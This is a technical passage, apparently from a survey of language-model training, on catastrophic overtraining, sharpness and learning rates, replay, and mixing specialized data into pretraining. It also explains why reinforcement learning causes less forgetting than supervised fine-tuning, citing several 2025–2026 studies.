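Researchers took released checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, and fine-tuned them on instruction data. For each checkpoint, they used the learning rate that gave the best score on the target task. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always helped. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent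 lower on general tests such as school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of models pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, half as many.

The result depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving the image scores, although some of the general scores fell. They also found no catastrophic overtraining in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, up to 3 trillion tokens. That model may not have been trained on enough tokens to show the effect. Three trillion tokens is about 3,000 per weight for the small model but about 430 per weight for the larger one, which would need 21 trillion to reach the same ratio. It is unknown whether the ratio is what matters.

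### Growing sensitivity

Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. To test this, they pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained longer. At first, pretraining improved the models faster than their sensitivity grew, so the noisy models improved too. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and further pretraining made the noisy models worse. With more noise, this happened earlier in pretraining.

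Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. Even when Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the target task, extending pretraining eventually worsened perplexity on web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets and perplexity on the target task for two.

A simple network shows how learning more can make the weights more fragile. It multiplies its input by two matrices, W₂ and then W₁, each with d rows and d columns. When such a network starts from small weights, it learns the patterns in its data one at a time, strongest first. It stores a pattern of strength σ as a product, with a factor of √σ in each matrix. Noise in one factor is multiplied by the other, so it does little harm while both are near zero. If the noise in every weight has standard deviation γ, learning the nth pattern changes the average loss of the noisy network by

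$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

The term −σ_n² is the decrease in loss from knowing the pattern, and 2dγ²σ_n is the increase from additional exposure to noise. Suppose d is 3, the strengths are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and 2dγ² is 0.2. Without noise, the loss falls from 1.26 to 0.26, then to 0.01 and 0. With noise, it falls from 1.29 to 0.49 and 0.34, then rises to 0.35. The loss rises at the end because the last pattern is so weak that learning it adds more loss through noise (0.02) than it removes (0.01).

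Fine-tuning can do similar damage in this network. It leaves a pattern at zero if pretraining never learned it, but moves a learned pattern to the strength the new task requires. Suppose the weakest pattern has strength 0.1 in the old task and 0.3 in the new one. If the network never learned the pattern, it adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the old task's loss. If the network learned it, fine-tuning moves it to 0.3, which adds (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04. The model with less pretraining then has a lower loss on the old task.

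This happens only when the new task needs a pattern at more than twice its old strength. To prove that overtraining is inevitable, Springer and colleagues likewise assume that the new task relies on the weaker patterns much more strongly than the old one did. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained solution delays the turning point but also makes the network learn the new task less well.

### Too many tokens or too low a learning rate

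The OLMo-1B checkpoints all come from a single training run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints have both more training tokens and a lower learning rate than earlier ones. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the falling learning rate causes much of the harm.

The argument starts from sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around the current weights. If a single weight at distance z from the minimum has loss ½hz², where h is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance by 1 − ηh. The weight therefore moves away from the minimum if h is greater than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, training is stable only where the curvature is below 20. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raises this limit to 200. If the weight then settles where the curvature is 100 and fine-tuning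 returns to a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by −9.

This limit is not exact for language models, which train with Adam on random batches. Rofin and colleagues therefore estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness rose during the pretraining of all five models they tested. In two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining, and sharpness stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped in SmolLM3 at exactly that point, which the number of tokens alone would not explain.

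Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Springer and colleagues' results on small models are also evidence against the final learning rate being the only cause, because it fell to zero in every run and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But a longer cosine schedule spends more steps at low learning rates. With the same batch size, a run of 128 billion tokens spends 32 times as many steps at these rates as a run of 4 billion, so this experiment does not fully separate the two explanations.

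If sharpness is the problem, developers can reduce it during pretraining. Rofin and colleagues suggest a higher learning rate or a shorter decay, and cite *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) as evidence that controlling sharpness reduces forgetting. People who only fine-tune can use a lower learning rate. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each on Anthropic-HH. At the same training loss, models fine-tuned with higher learning rates had forgotten more. Early in the fine-tuning of one model, lengthening a step changed the internal features in proportion to its length but gave diminishing reductions in loss, so larger steps changed the features more for the same reduction in loss.

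Learning rates are usually chosen by performance on the new task alone, which can hide this loss of general abilities. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to use software tools. A setting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than a more aggressive setting, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's general abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so 1.03 points is a difference of one example.

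Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate by the target score in this way. They might have found a smaller decline with a rule that also counted general abilities, although Joshi and colleagues did not compare models with different amounts of pretraining. Springer and colleagues report that lower learning rates can delay the turning point but sometimes weaken the result on the target task.

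### Adding pretraining text to the OLMo-1B experiment

Patil and colleagues repeated the OLMo-1B experiment to see whether a different transition would prevent the decline. They took seven checkpoints, from 1.38 to 3.09 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH and on Tulu-v1, a mixture of instruction datasets. They compared a hard switch, which used instruction data alone, with loss smoothing, which faded out the pretraining loss over 16, 64 or 128 steps, and constant replay, which weighted the two losses equally throughout. With three learning rates and three random seeds, this made 630 runs.

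The fine-tuning was very short compared with pretraining. It took 141 steps (about 37 million instruction tokens) on Anthropic-HH and 483 steps (about 127 million) on Tulu-v1. For the old data, Patil and colleagues used up to 500 million tokens from the main sources of OLMo's pretraining text, in their original proportions.

A larger model, Llama 3 70B, scored instruction following by comparing each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The score for general abilities was the average of five standard tests. The learning rate was chosen twice, once by the instruction score and once by the general score.

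With the hard switch, performance declined with longer pretraining, as Springer and colleagues had found. Smoothing and constant replay largely removed the decline, and in some cases performance kept rising. The best result on Tulu-v1 came from a smoothed run that started from the last checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained one. Evidently, the model could still be fine-tuned well after the extra pretraining.

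Patil and colleagues conclude that catastrophic overtraining depends partly on the path from one objective to the other. The success of constant replay complicates this conclusion, because instruction data make up half of its loss from the first step. Including some pretraining text may matter more than introducing the instruction data gradually. In the DomainNet experiment, keeping ImageNet data likewise mattered far more than the schedule.

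Some of the advantage of smoothing and replay may come from the limited search over learning rates. Patil and colleagues tried only three, the lowest being 0.00001, and the hard switch might have done better with a lower one. They also had no separate validation data, so they chose the learning rates using the same scores they report. Every method benefited from this, but smoothing was also tried with three ramp lengths, which gave nine combinations to choose from instead of three.

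The later checkpoints also still combine more tokens with a lower learning rate, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two replay protects against. It is also unclear whether larger models need this protection, since Springer and colleagues saw no catastrophic overtraining at 7 billion weights. Comparing SmolLM3 checkpoints from just before and just after its learning rate began to fall would help separate the effect of the learning rate from that of more tokens.

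### Replay can improve the target task

Kotha and Liang found that replay, which developers normally use to protect old abilities, can also help a model learn the new task, though developers might expect it to slow that learning. They trained small models on 4 billion tokens in total, of which only 4 million were specialized (instructions, mathematics or code), though the models could repeat these. They mixed fresh general web text into the second stage and shortened the first to keep the total number of steps the same.

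Each gain is measured as the amount of specialized data that training without replay would have needed to reach the same loss. The table compares each method with its own baseline, and a value of 1 means no gain.

| Specialized data | Replay in ordinary fine-tuning | Replay with a single schedule | Single schedule, with some specialized data moved earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1.87 | 2.06 | 4.80 |
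| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 | 2.49 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Training on less relevant text can improve a specialized model. In the two-weight model, keeping the old example ruled out weights that fit the new example only by accident. Kotha and Liang similarly suggest that replay reduces overfitting to a small dataset. They also observed a brief instability at the start of fine-tuning, which replay slightly reduced.

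Replay helped most when the first stage contained no specialized data. When three-quarters of the specialized data had already appeared in that stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt.

Kotha and Liang also tested replay on models with 8 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 32.9 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on demonstrations of web browsing, and adding general instruction data raised this by up to 4.5 percent. For continued pretraining, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, a language that makes up about 0.035 percent of one large web archive. Replay improved accuracy on Basque reasoning questions by up to 2 percent. Replay helped even though they did not have Llama's original training data and used similar public text instead.

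These gains are modest, and replay requires extra computation. If a share ρ of the fine-tuning steps uses old data, training on all the new data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps. A share of one half therefore doubles the number of steps, although fine-tuning is usually short.

### Putting fine-tuning data into pretraining

The last column of Kotha and Liang's results suggests that developers could instead make the shift smaller before it happens. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. They pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, replacing up to 5 percent of the general text with specialized data, and then fine-tuned the models on the same specialized data as usual. Each of the three specialized datasets had about 300 million tokens, so a 5 percent share meant repeating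 a dataset about 33 times.

The table compares these models with models pretrained only on general text. The last column gives the fraction by which early mixing narrowed the gap between ordinary models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

| Specialized data | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Gap to the 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
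| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

On music notation, early mixing reached the ordinary model's final loss with about 114 billion tokens of pretraining instead of 200 billion. The small model beat the larger one only on mathematical proofs. The reductions in loss look small, but at some pretraining lengths they came with gains of up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and 4 on a music theory test.

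Early mixing also reduced forgetting. A model that has already trained on some of the specialized data starts fine-tuning with a lower loss, so its weights need to change less. The models also overfit less when the specialized data was repeated during pretraining. They tolerated dozens of repetitions there, whereas in fine-tuning the loss on unseen specialized text began to rise after about five passes through the data. Baek and colleagues attribute this to the general text mixed in with the specialized examples during pretraining, which makes them harder to memorize.

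Replay during fine-tuning was less effective than early mixing. On music notation, 10 percent replay improved the ordinary model, but it still performed much worse than a model with early mixing and no replay. Baek and colleagues do not know why the effects of the two kinds of mixing differ so much.

Mixing specialized data into pretraining early works less well when the dataset is small, because long pretraining repeats it too often. With 30 million specialized tokens, adding them only in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better. With 3 million, even adding them that late caused too much overfitting.

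Baek and colleagues found larger gains for data that differed more from ordinary web text. Kotha and Liang's results don't follow this pattern, since code differed most from their general text but gained nothing from early mixing beyond what replay gave. The two studies used very different amounts of specialized data, which may explain some of the disagreement. Neither used early mixing to test catastrophic overtraining, and Baek and colleagues did not study instruction data.

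For someone who starts from a downloaded model, pretraining is already over. Baek and colleagues argue that pretraining a small specialized model may still save that person money, because it is cheaper to run than a large fine-tuned one. They put the break-even point at about 1 trillion tokens of use. Below that, fine-tuning the larger model is cheaper, and replay is the remedy still available.

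## From imitating examples to maximizing reward in language models

After instruction tuning, many developers switch a language model to reinforcement learning. The model then writes its own answers, and a program or a second model scores them. For a math problem, the program may check only the final number. The prompts can stay the same, but the model no longer has a good answer to copy.

### The two losses

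For a prompt x and an answer y, the SFT loss and the policy-gradient loss, which most reinforcement learning for language models uses in some form, look much alike:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PG}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here π is the model's policy and q is the fixed source of the example answers, such as people or a stronger model. Both losses use the log-probability of a whole answer. In SFT, the answers come from q and are weighted equally, while in the policy-gradient loss they come from the current model and each is weighted by its advantage A, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average reward for that prompt.

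Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, estimates this average from a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose one answer out of four is right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. (The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.) Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

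The value of the policy-gradient loss is not a useful measure of performance. The loss exists to produce the right gradient. Since the gradient of π is π times the gradient of log π, the average reward r for a prompt has the gradient

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

This is also the gradient of the policy-gradient loss, apart from the sign, if we treat the sampled answers as fixed and use the reward as the weight. Using the advantage instead makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. Subtracting a constant from every reward subtracts a multiple of Σπ∇log π from the average gradient. This sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the sum is zero.

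### Whether the loss really changes

When correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the wrong answers drop out of the policy-gradient loss, leaving the SFT loss on the model's own correct answers. The prompts and the formula are the same as in SFT, and only the source of the answers changes. This is a signal shift under the convention that a loss shift requires a new formula for comparing output with signal. Unlike the new labels when photographs are relabelled, these new signals depend on the model's parameters.

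Finer rewards fit the same description, because weighting an answer amounts to changing how often it appears. Negative rewards fit too, because adding a constant to all rewards can make them positive without changing the average gradient. One could also count the reward as the signal, and then the signal and the loss change together. Practical algorithms alter the loss in other ways, for example by adding a KL penalty or limiting the size of each update. But if the source of the answers is the main change, an experiment that varies only the source should reproduce most of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning.

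### Forgetting at equal accuracy

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT and reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT answers came from larger models, and the researchers kept only correct ones. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas including common sense, general knowledge and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

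Because the learning rate and other settings affect forgetting, the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new task while scores on earlier tasks hardly changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop on earlier tasks. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

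The researchers needed hundreds of runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they built a toy task from handwritten digits. A small network gives each picture a label from 0 to 9, but only has to get odd or even right, so any even label is correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognizing clothes, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while the reward version accepted any label that was correctly odd or even.

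They then fitted a curve relating forgetting to each of several measures of change. Each R² in the table is the share of the variation in forgetting that the corresponding curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from base model to tuned model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from tuned model to base model, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the two models' predictions | 0.80 |
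| Squared-distance measure of change in predictions | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. In the language models, the first measure reached an R² of 0.71. Computing it requires no old data, so a developer could monitor it during training.

Shenfeld and colleagues also chose the SFT labels deliberately, to test whether distance from the base model causes forgetting or only predicts it. For each picture, they drew labels from the always-correct distribution closest to the base model's predictions. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on labels from a network trained with rewards caused about as much forgetting as that network had shown. In this small task, forgetting depended more on the distribution of the answers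 than on the algorithm.

### Staying close to the old answers

Suppose that on one prompt a model gives one right answer, A, with probability 0.5, another right answer, B, with probability 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.4. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives A a probability of 5/6 and B a probability of 1/6. The KL divergence from this policy to the original one is

$$\tfrac{5}{6}\ln\frac{5/6}{0.5} + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln\frac{1/6}{0.1} = \ln\tfrac{5}{3} \approx 0.51$$

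No policy that is always right has a smaller divergence. If the SFT examples contain only B, training moves the probability of B towards 1 and the divergence towards ln 10, or 2.30. Both policies are always right, but SFT has changed the model far more. Examples containing only A would have led to a divergence of 0.69, so SFT can also stay close to the original model if the examples are answers that already had a high probability under it.

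The best predictor in the toy task takes the two policies in the opposite order, from base to tuned. It is infinite if the tuned model never gives an answer that the base model sometimes gives, but real networks don't reach a probability of exactly zero. If both tuned models still give wrong answers 1 percent of the time, and the one that imitates B also gives A 1 percent of the time, the predictor is 1.2 for rescaling and 3.2 for imitation.

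Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning finds the policy that diverges least from the starting policy among those that always answer correctly. The rewards must be 1 or 0, and the possible policies must form a mathematically convenient family that contains an always-correct policy. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. The proof treats training as repeatedly discarding the current policy's wrong answers and fitting the policy to the answers that remain.

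The proof also assumes that each fit is nearly perfect, whereas ordinary training takes one small step and then samples again. In the example, if the model has one adjustable score for each answer, A's score rises five times as fast as B's at first, because the model samples A five times as often. By the time 99 percent of the answers are right, A has a probability of about 0.96 and B about 0.03, so their ratio is no longer 5 to 1. The divergence is then 0.55 and slowly approaches 0.69 as B disappears. It stays far below 2.30, but the model loses variety. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, report the same tendency in a mathematical model of reasoning, where a policy without a KL penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

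### Testing the source of the answers

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the two differences between SFT and GRPO. GRPO samples answers from the current model and learns from both right and wrong ones, while SFT learns from right answers by another model. 1–0 REINFORCE, a simpler method than GRPO, also samples from the current model but ignores wrong answers. SimPO learns from both right and wrong answers, all from other sources.

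The two methods that sampled from the current model caused little forgetting, and the other two caused much more. Negative examples made hardly any difference, as one would expect if their main effect is to reduce noise. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), Lai, Zhao and colleagues had instead attributed the reduced forgetting to the way the algorithm computes advantages.

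In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that on-policy data explains the difference. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general-knowledge questions or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points; a negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is the classical policy-gradient algorithm, which uses rewards without converting them into advantages.

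| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
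| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but forgot similarly little, so GRPO's advantage estimates seem to help mainly with learning. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions. But on-policy data doesn't guarantee a better trade-off. When Qwen was trained on instructions, REINFORCE lost about half a point on other tasks for each point it gained, while SFT lost about a quarter of a point.

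Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forgetting and the KL divergence from the base model, with a correlation of 0.52 (R² of about 0.27) across all their models, methods and tasks. For example, a small Llama model dropped 28.9 points after SFT on the knowledge questions, with a divergence of 48, but only 24.2 points after SFT on Countdown, with a divergence of 1,255. Combining tasks probably weakens the correlation, because the divergence is summed over an answer's tokens and so depends on its length. For both small models in the detailed comparison, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop on every task. KL divergence separates reinforcement learning from SFT well, but it is much less reliable for comparing SFT runs.

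In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) even found better retention after reinforcement learning despite a larger divergence. But they measured the divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, and tested only one model, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. They suggest that forgetting depends on whether training preserves the attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) that a task relies on. After reinforcement learning, the model kept about 68 percent of the base model's relevant heads, compared with 52 percent after SFT alone.

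### Forward and reverse KL

Chen and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy data through the two directions of the KL divergence. Let π* be the ideal policy. If the examples come from π*, the SFT loss equals the forward divergence D(π*‖π) plus a constant. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β minimizes the reverse divergence D(π‖π*), where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

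and π₀ is the starting policy. This has the same form as the ideal policy in ANCHOR. For the earlier example with β = 0.25, it gives A a probability of 0.82, B 0.16 and the wrong answers 0.01.

Forward KL is large when the policy gives little probability to outputs that are common under the target, so minimizing it spreads the policy's probability over everything in the target. Reverse KL is large when the policy gives substantial probability to outputs that are rare under the target, so minimizing it can concentrate the policy on one part of the target. We might therefore expect training with reverse KL, including reinforcement learning, to cause more forgetting.

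A simulation with a single bell curve as the policy matched this expectation. The ideal policy had a large bell curve at −3 for the old behaviour and a smaller one at 3.5 for the new behaviour, and training started with the policy near the old one. When training raised the policy's overlap with the new curve by 90 percentage points, its overlap with the old curve fell by 64 points under forward KL and 70 points under reverse KL.

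The result reversed when the policy itself had two bell curves, one near the old behaviour and one at 0.5. Reverse KL moved the second curve to 3.5 and barely changed the first. Forward KL reached the same gain but took probability away from the old curve, which reduced overlap by 12 points. With a lower learning rate, forward KL did not learn the new behaviour. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-curve policy because they have many separate behaviours. Even in this simulation, reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the second curve started farther from its target.

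Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed a similar two-part policy mathematically. Suppose the old and new behaviours don't overlap and the policy has already learned both perfectly, so that training only has to set the weight b of the old behaviour. The two losses in their comparison are then

$$\text{forward, new data only: } \ln\frac{1}{1-b} \qquad\quad \text{reverse, old and new: } b\ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

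where a is the weight that the old behaviour should have. If a and b are both 0.75, the policy is already ideal and the reverse loss is zero. The forward loss is ln 4, or 1.39, and falls to zero only when b does. SFT on new data therefore erases the old behaviour even though the model knows both perfectly.

However, this comparison gives the two methods different targets, and only the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) raises this point about the analysis, although Balasubramanian is an author of both papers. If forward KL also uses the mixture of old and new behaviour, its minimum is at b = a too. If reverse KL uses the new behaviour alone, it is infinite for any b above zero, so minimizing it would erase the old behaviour, just as forward KL does with that target. In this simple model, whether the old behaviour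 survives depends on the target and not on the direction of the divergence. Chen and colleagues' forward-KL simulations also sampled only the new behaviour, so the same objection may apply to them.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also found that replay works differently in the two methods. In SFT, replay changes the target, so if a tenth of the data is old, the old behaviour ends up with a weight of 0.1. In their version of reinforcement learning, the target already includes the old behaviour, but a small batch may contain no examples of it. If the old behaviour has a weight of 0.05, about 19 percent of batches of 32 answers will miss it. Replay prevents this without changing the target.

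The two-part policy also leaves out prompts, and most forgetting in a language model concerns prompts that the new training never uses, for which neither loss has a target. GRPO also caused little forgetting even without a KL penalty, when nothing in its loss refers to the old policy. The direction of the divergence is therefore at best an incomplete explanation.

### Stored answers and fresh answers

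Another result from Chen and colleagues suggests that it matters when the model writes its answers. In one version of SFT, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the correct ones for training. After training on its own correct answers to the knowledge questions, the small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 after SFT on another model's answers and only 0.3 after GRPO. The large loss is unexpected because the model's own correct answers come from the rescaled distribution closest to the starting policy.

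This is likely because five answers are a very small sample of what a model could write. If the starting model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. If SFT then fits five such answers perfectly, giving each a probability of 0.2, the KL divergence from the tuned policy to the starting policy is about 21, even though the starting model wrote all five. In the toy task, each picture had only ten possible labels, so SFT could learn the distribution instead of memorizing samples.

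Training on fresh answers puts less pressure on the model to memorize than training on stored ones. If the model already answers a prompt correctly every time, GRPO has no gradient for that prompt. REINFORCE has a gradient for each batch, but it averages to zero because an answer that gains probability in one batch loses it to other answers in the next. SFT on stored answers keeps raising the probability of those particular wordings as long as training continues. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with stored answers, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then gained less on the target task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two.

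Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic explanation of why a large change on the new prompts damages performance on others. Liang and colleagues offer one for a simple linear classifier. Each class has several equally correct wordings, such as "yes" and "indeed" for one class and "no" and "nope" for the other. The model scores each wording and outputs the one with the highest score.

Suppose that on an old prompt both negative wordings score 1 and both positive wordings, "yes" and "indeed", score 0, so the model correctly answers "no". On a new task, the example answers always use "yes" and never "indeed". SFT learns this preference, and because the old prompt resembles the new ones, the score of "yes" on the old prompt rises to 1.5 and that of "indeed" falls to −1.5. The average score of the positive wordings is still 0, but "yes" now scores higher than "no", so the model answers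 wrongly. Every new training example was correct, and the model got the old prompt wrong only because it learned how the teacher phrased its answers.

A reward that accepts any correct wording creates no such preference if the model starts without one and training uses exact gradients. Liang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning then keeps perfect accuracy on both tasks, while SFT makes errors on both for some time. With small enough steps, further SFT eventually removes these errors. In simulations with eight tasks, the difference in average behaviour disappeared when the teacher had no preferred wordings. Real models write long answers and already prefer some wordings, so it is unclear how much of their forgetting this explains.

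### When reinforcement learning forgets too

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems made both models tested, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, better at mathematics. On many unrelated tasks, however, one model improved and the other got worse. SFT caused broader forgetting, but not on every test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the Qwen model did better after SFT than after reinforcement learning.

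The SFT examples came from Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of that model. Gemma trained on the same examples and got worse on every task outside mathematics. This fits the idea that SFT does less harm when the examples resemble the model's own output. SFT also used a learning rate fifty times that of reinforcement learning, so the source of the examples may not explain the whole difference between the methods.

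Cheng and colleagues explain forgetting under reinforcement learning by dividing reasoning into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Suppose trial and error fails on the mathematics problems used for training but is the only strategy that works on a planning task. Reinforcement learning makes the model use trial and error less often on the mathematics problems, and also on the planning task if the two kinds of prompt have similar internal features. On-policy data does not prevent this, because the strategy does fail on the training prompts. In their model, SFT reinforces only the strategies in the teacher's examples, which can be better or worse for the planning task depending on what the teacher did.

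After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Training often raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems the model could solve within 1,024 attempts. Tests that allow only one attempt would miss this loss. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts instead rose from 34 to 51 percent.

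Forgetting under reinforcement learning is also an old problem. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the models got worse at some standard language tasks, which they called an alignment tax. They responded by adding a pretraining term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

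Training maximizes the whole expression. The first part is the reward with a KL penalty. The second part raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text z, weighted by γ, so it replays the old data with the old loss. Adding the second part greatly reduced the performance losses and worked better than strengthening the KL penalty, probably because the KL penalty compares the models only on the prompts used for reinforcement learning, while pretraining text covers much more.

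### SFT after reinforcement learning

Developers usually do SFT first, partly because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to start from. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 64 answers has only a 6 percent chance of containing a correct one. If none is correct, every advantage is zero. In Liang and colleagues' linear model, the reward update that changes the meaning of an answer equals the SFT update multiplied by the probability that the model is already right, so at a probability of 0.01 it is a hundredth as large.

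Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, note that SFT after reinforcement learning substantially reduces performance. They suggest that SFT overwrites what the model learned from reinforcement learning because SFT changes the weights much more in every layer. They also found that the changes from reinforcement learning are less redundant. When they undid a random half of the weight changes after training, average accuracy on reasoning tests fell from 35.5 to 29.9 percent for reinforcement learning, but only from 29.3 to 28.4 percent for SFT.

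Yuan and colleagues call the overwriting explanation a hypothesis and say the effect might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy task, the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly, so size is probably not the full explanation. SFT also pulls the model towards the wording and methods of its examples, even if reinforcement learning had found better ones.

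Their remedy, MIFO, alternates between SFT and reinforcement learning and limits what SFT can change. SFT uses only problems that the model often fails, and computes the loss only on the tokens the model is most uncertain about. MIFO also freezes the weights that changed most during reinforcement learning, then unfreezes them for the next round. It scored higher on reasoning than the previous best method while using 1.5 percent as much SFT data and about a fifth as much reinforcement learning data. Like surgical fine-tuning, MIFO protects some weights without needing old examples, but it chooses them by how much they changed during reinforcement learning.

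### Making SFT data nearly on-policy

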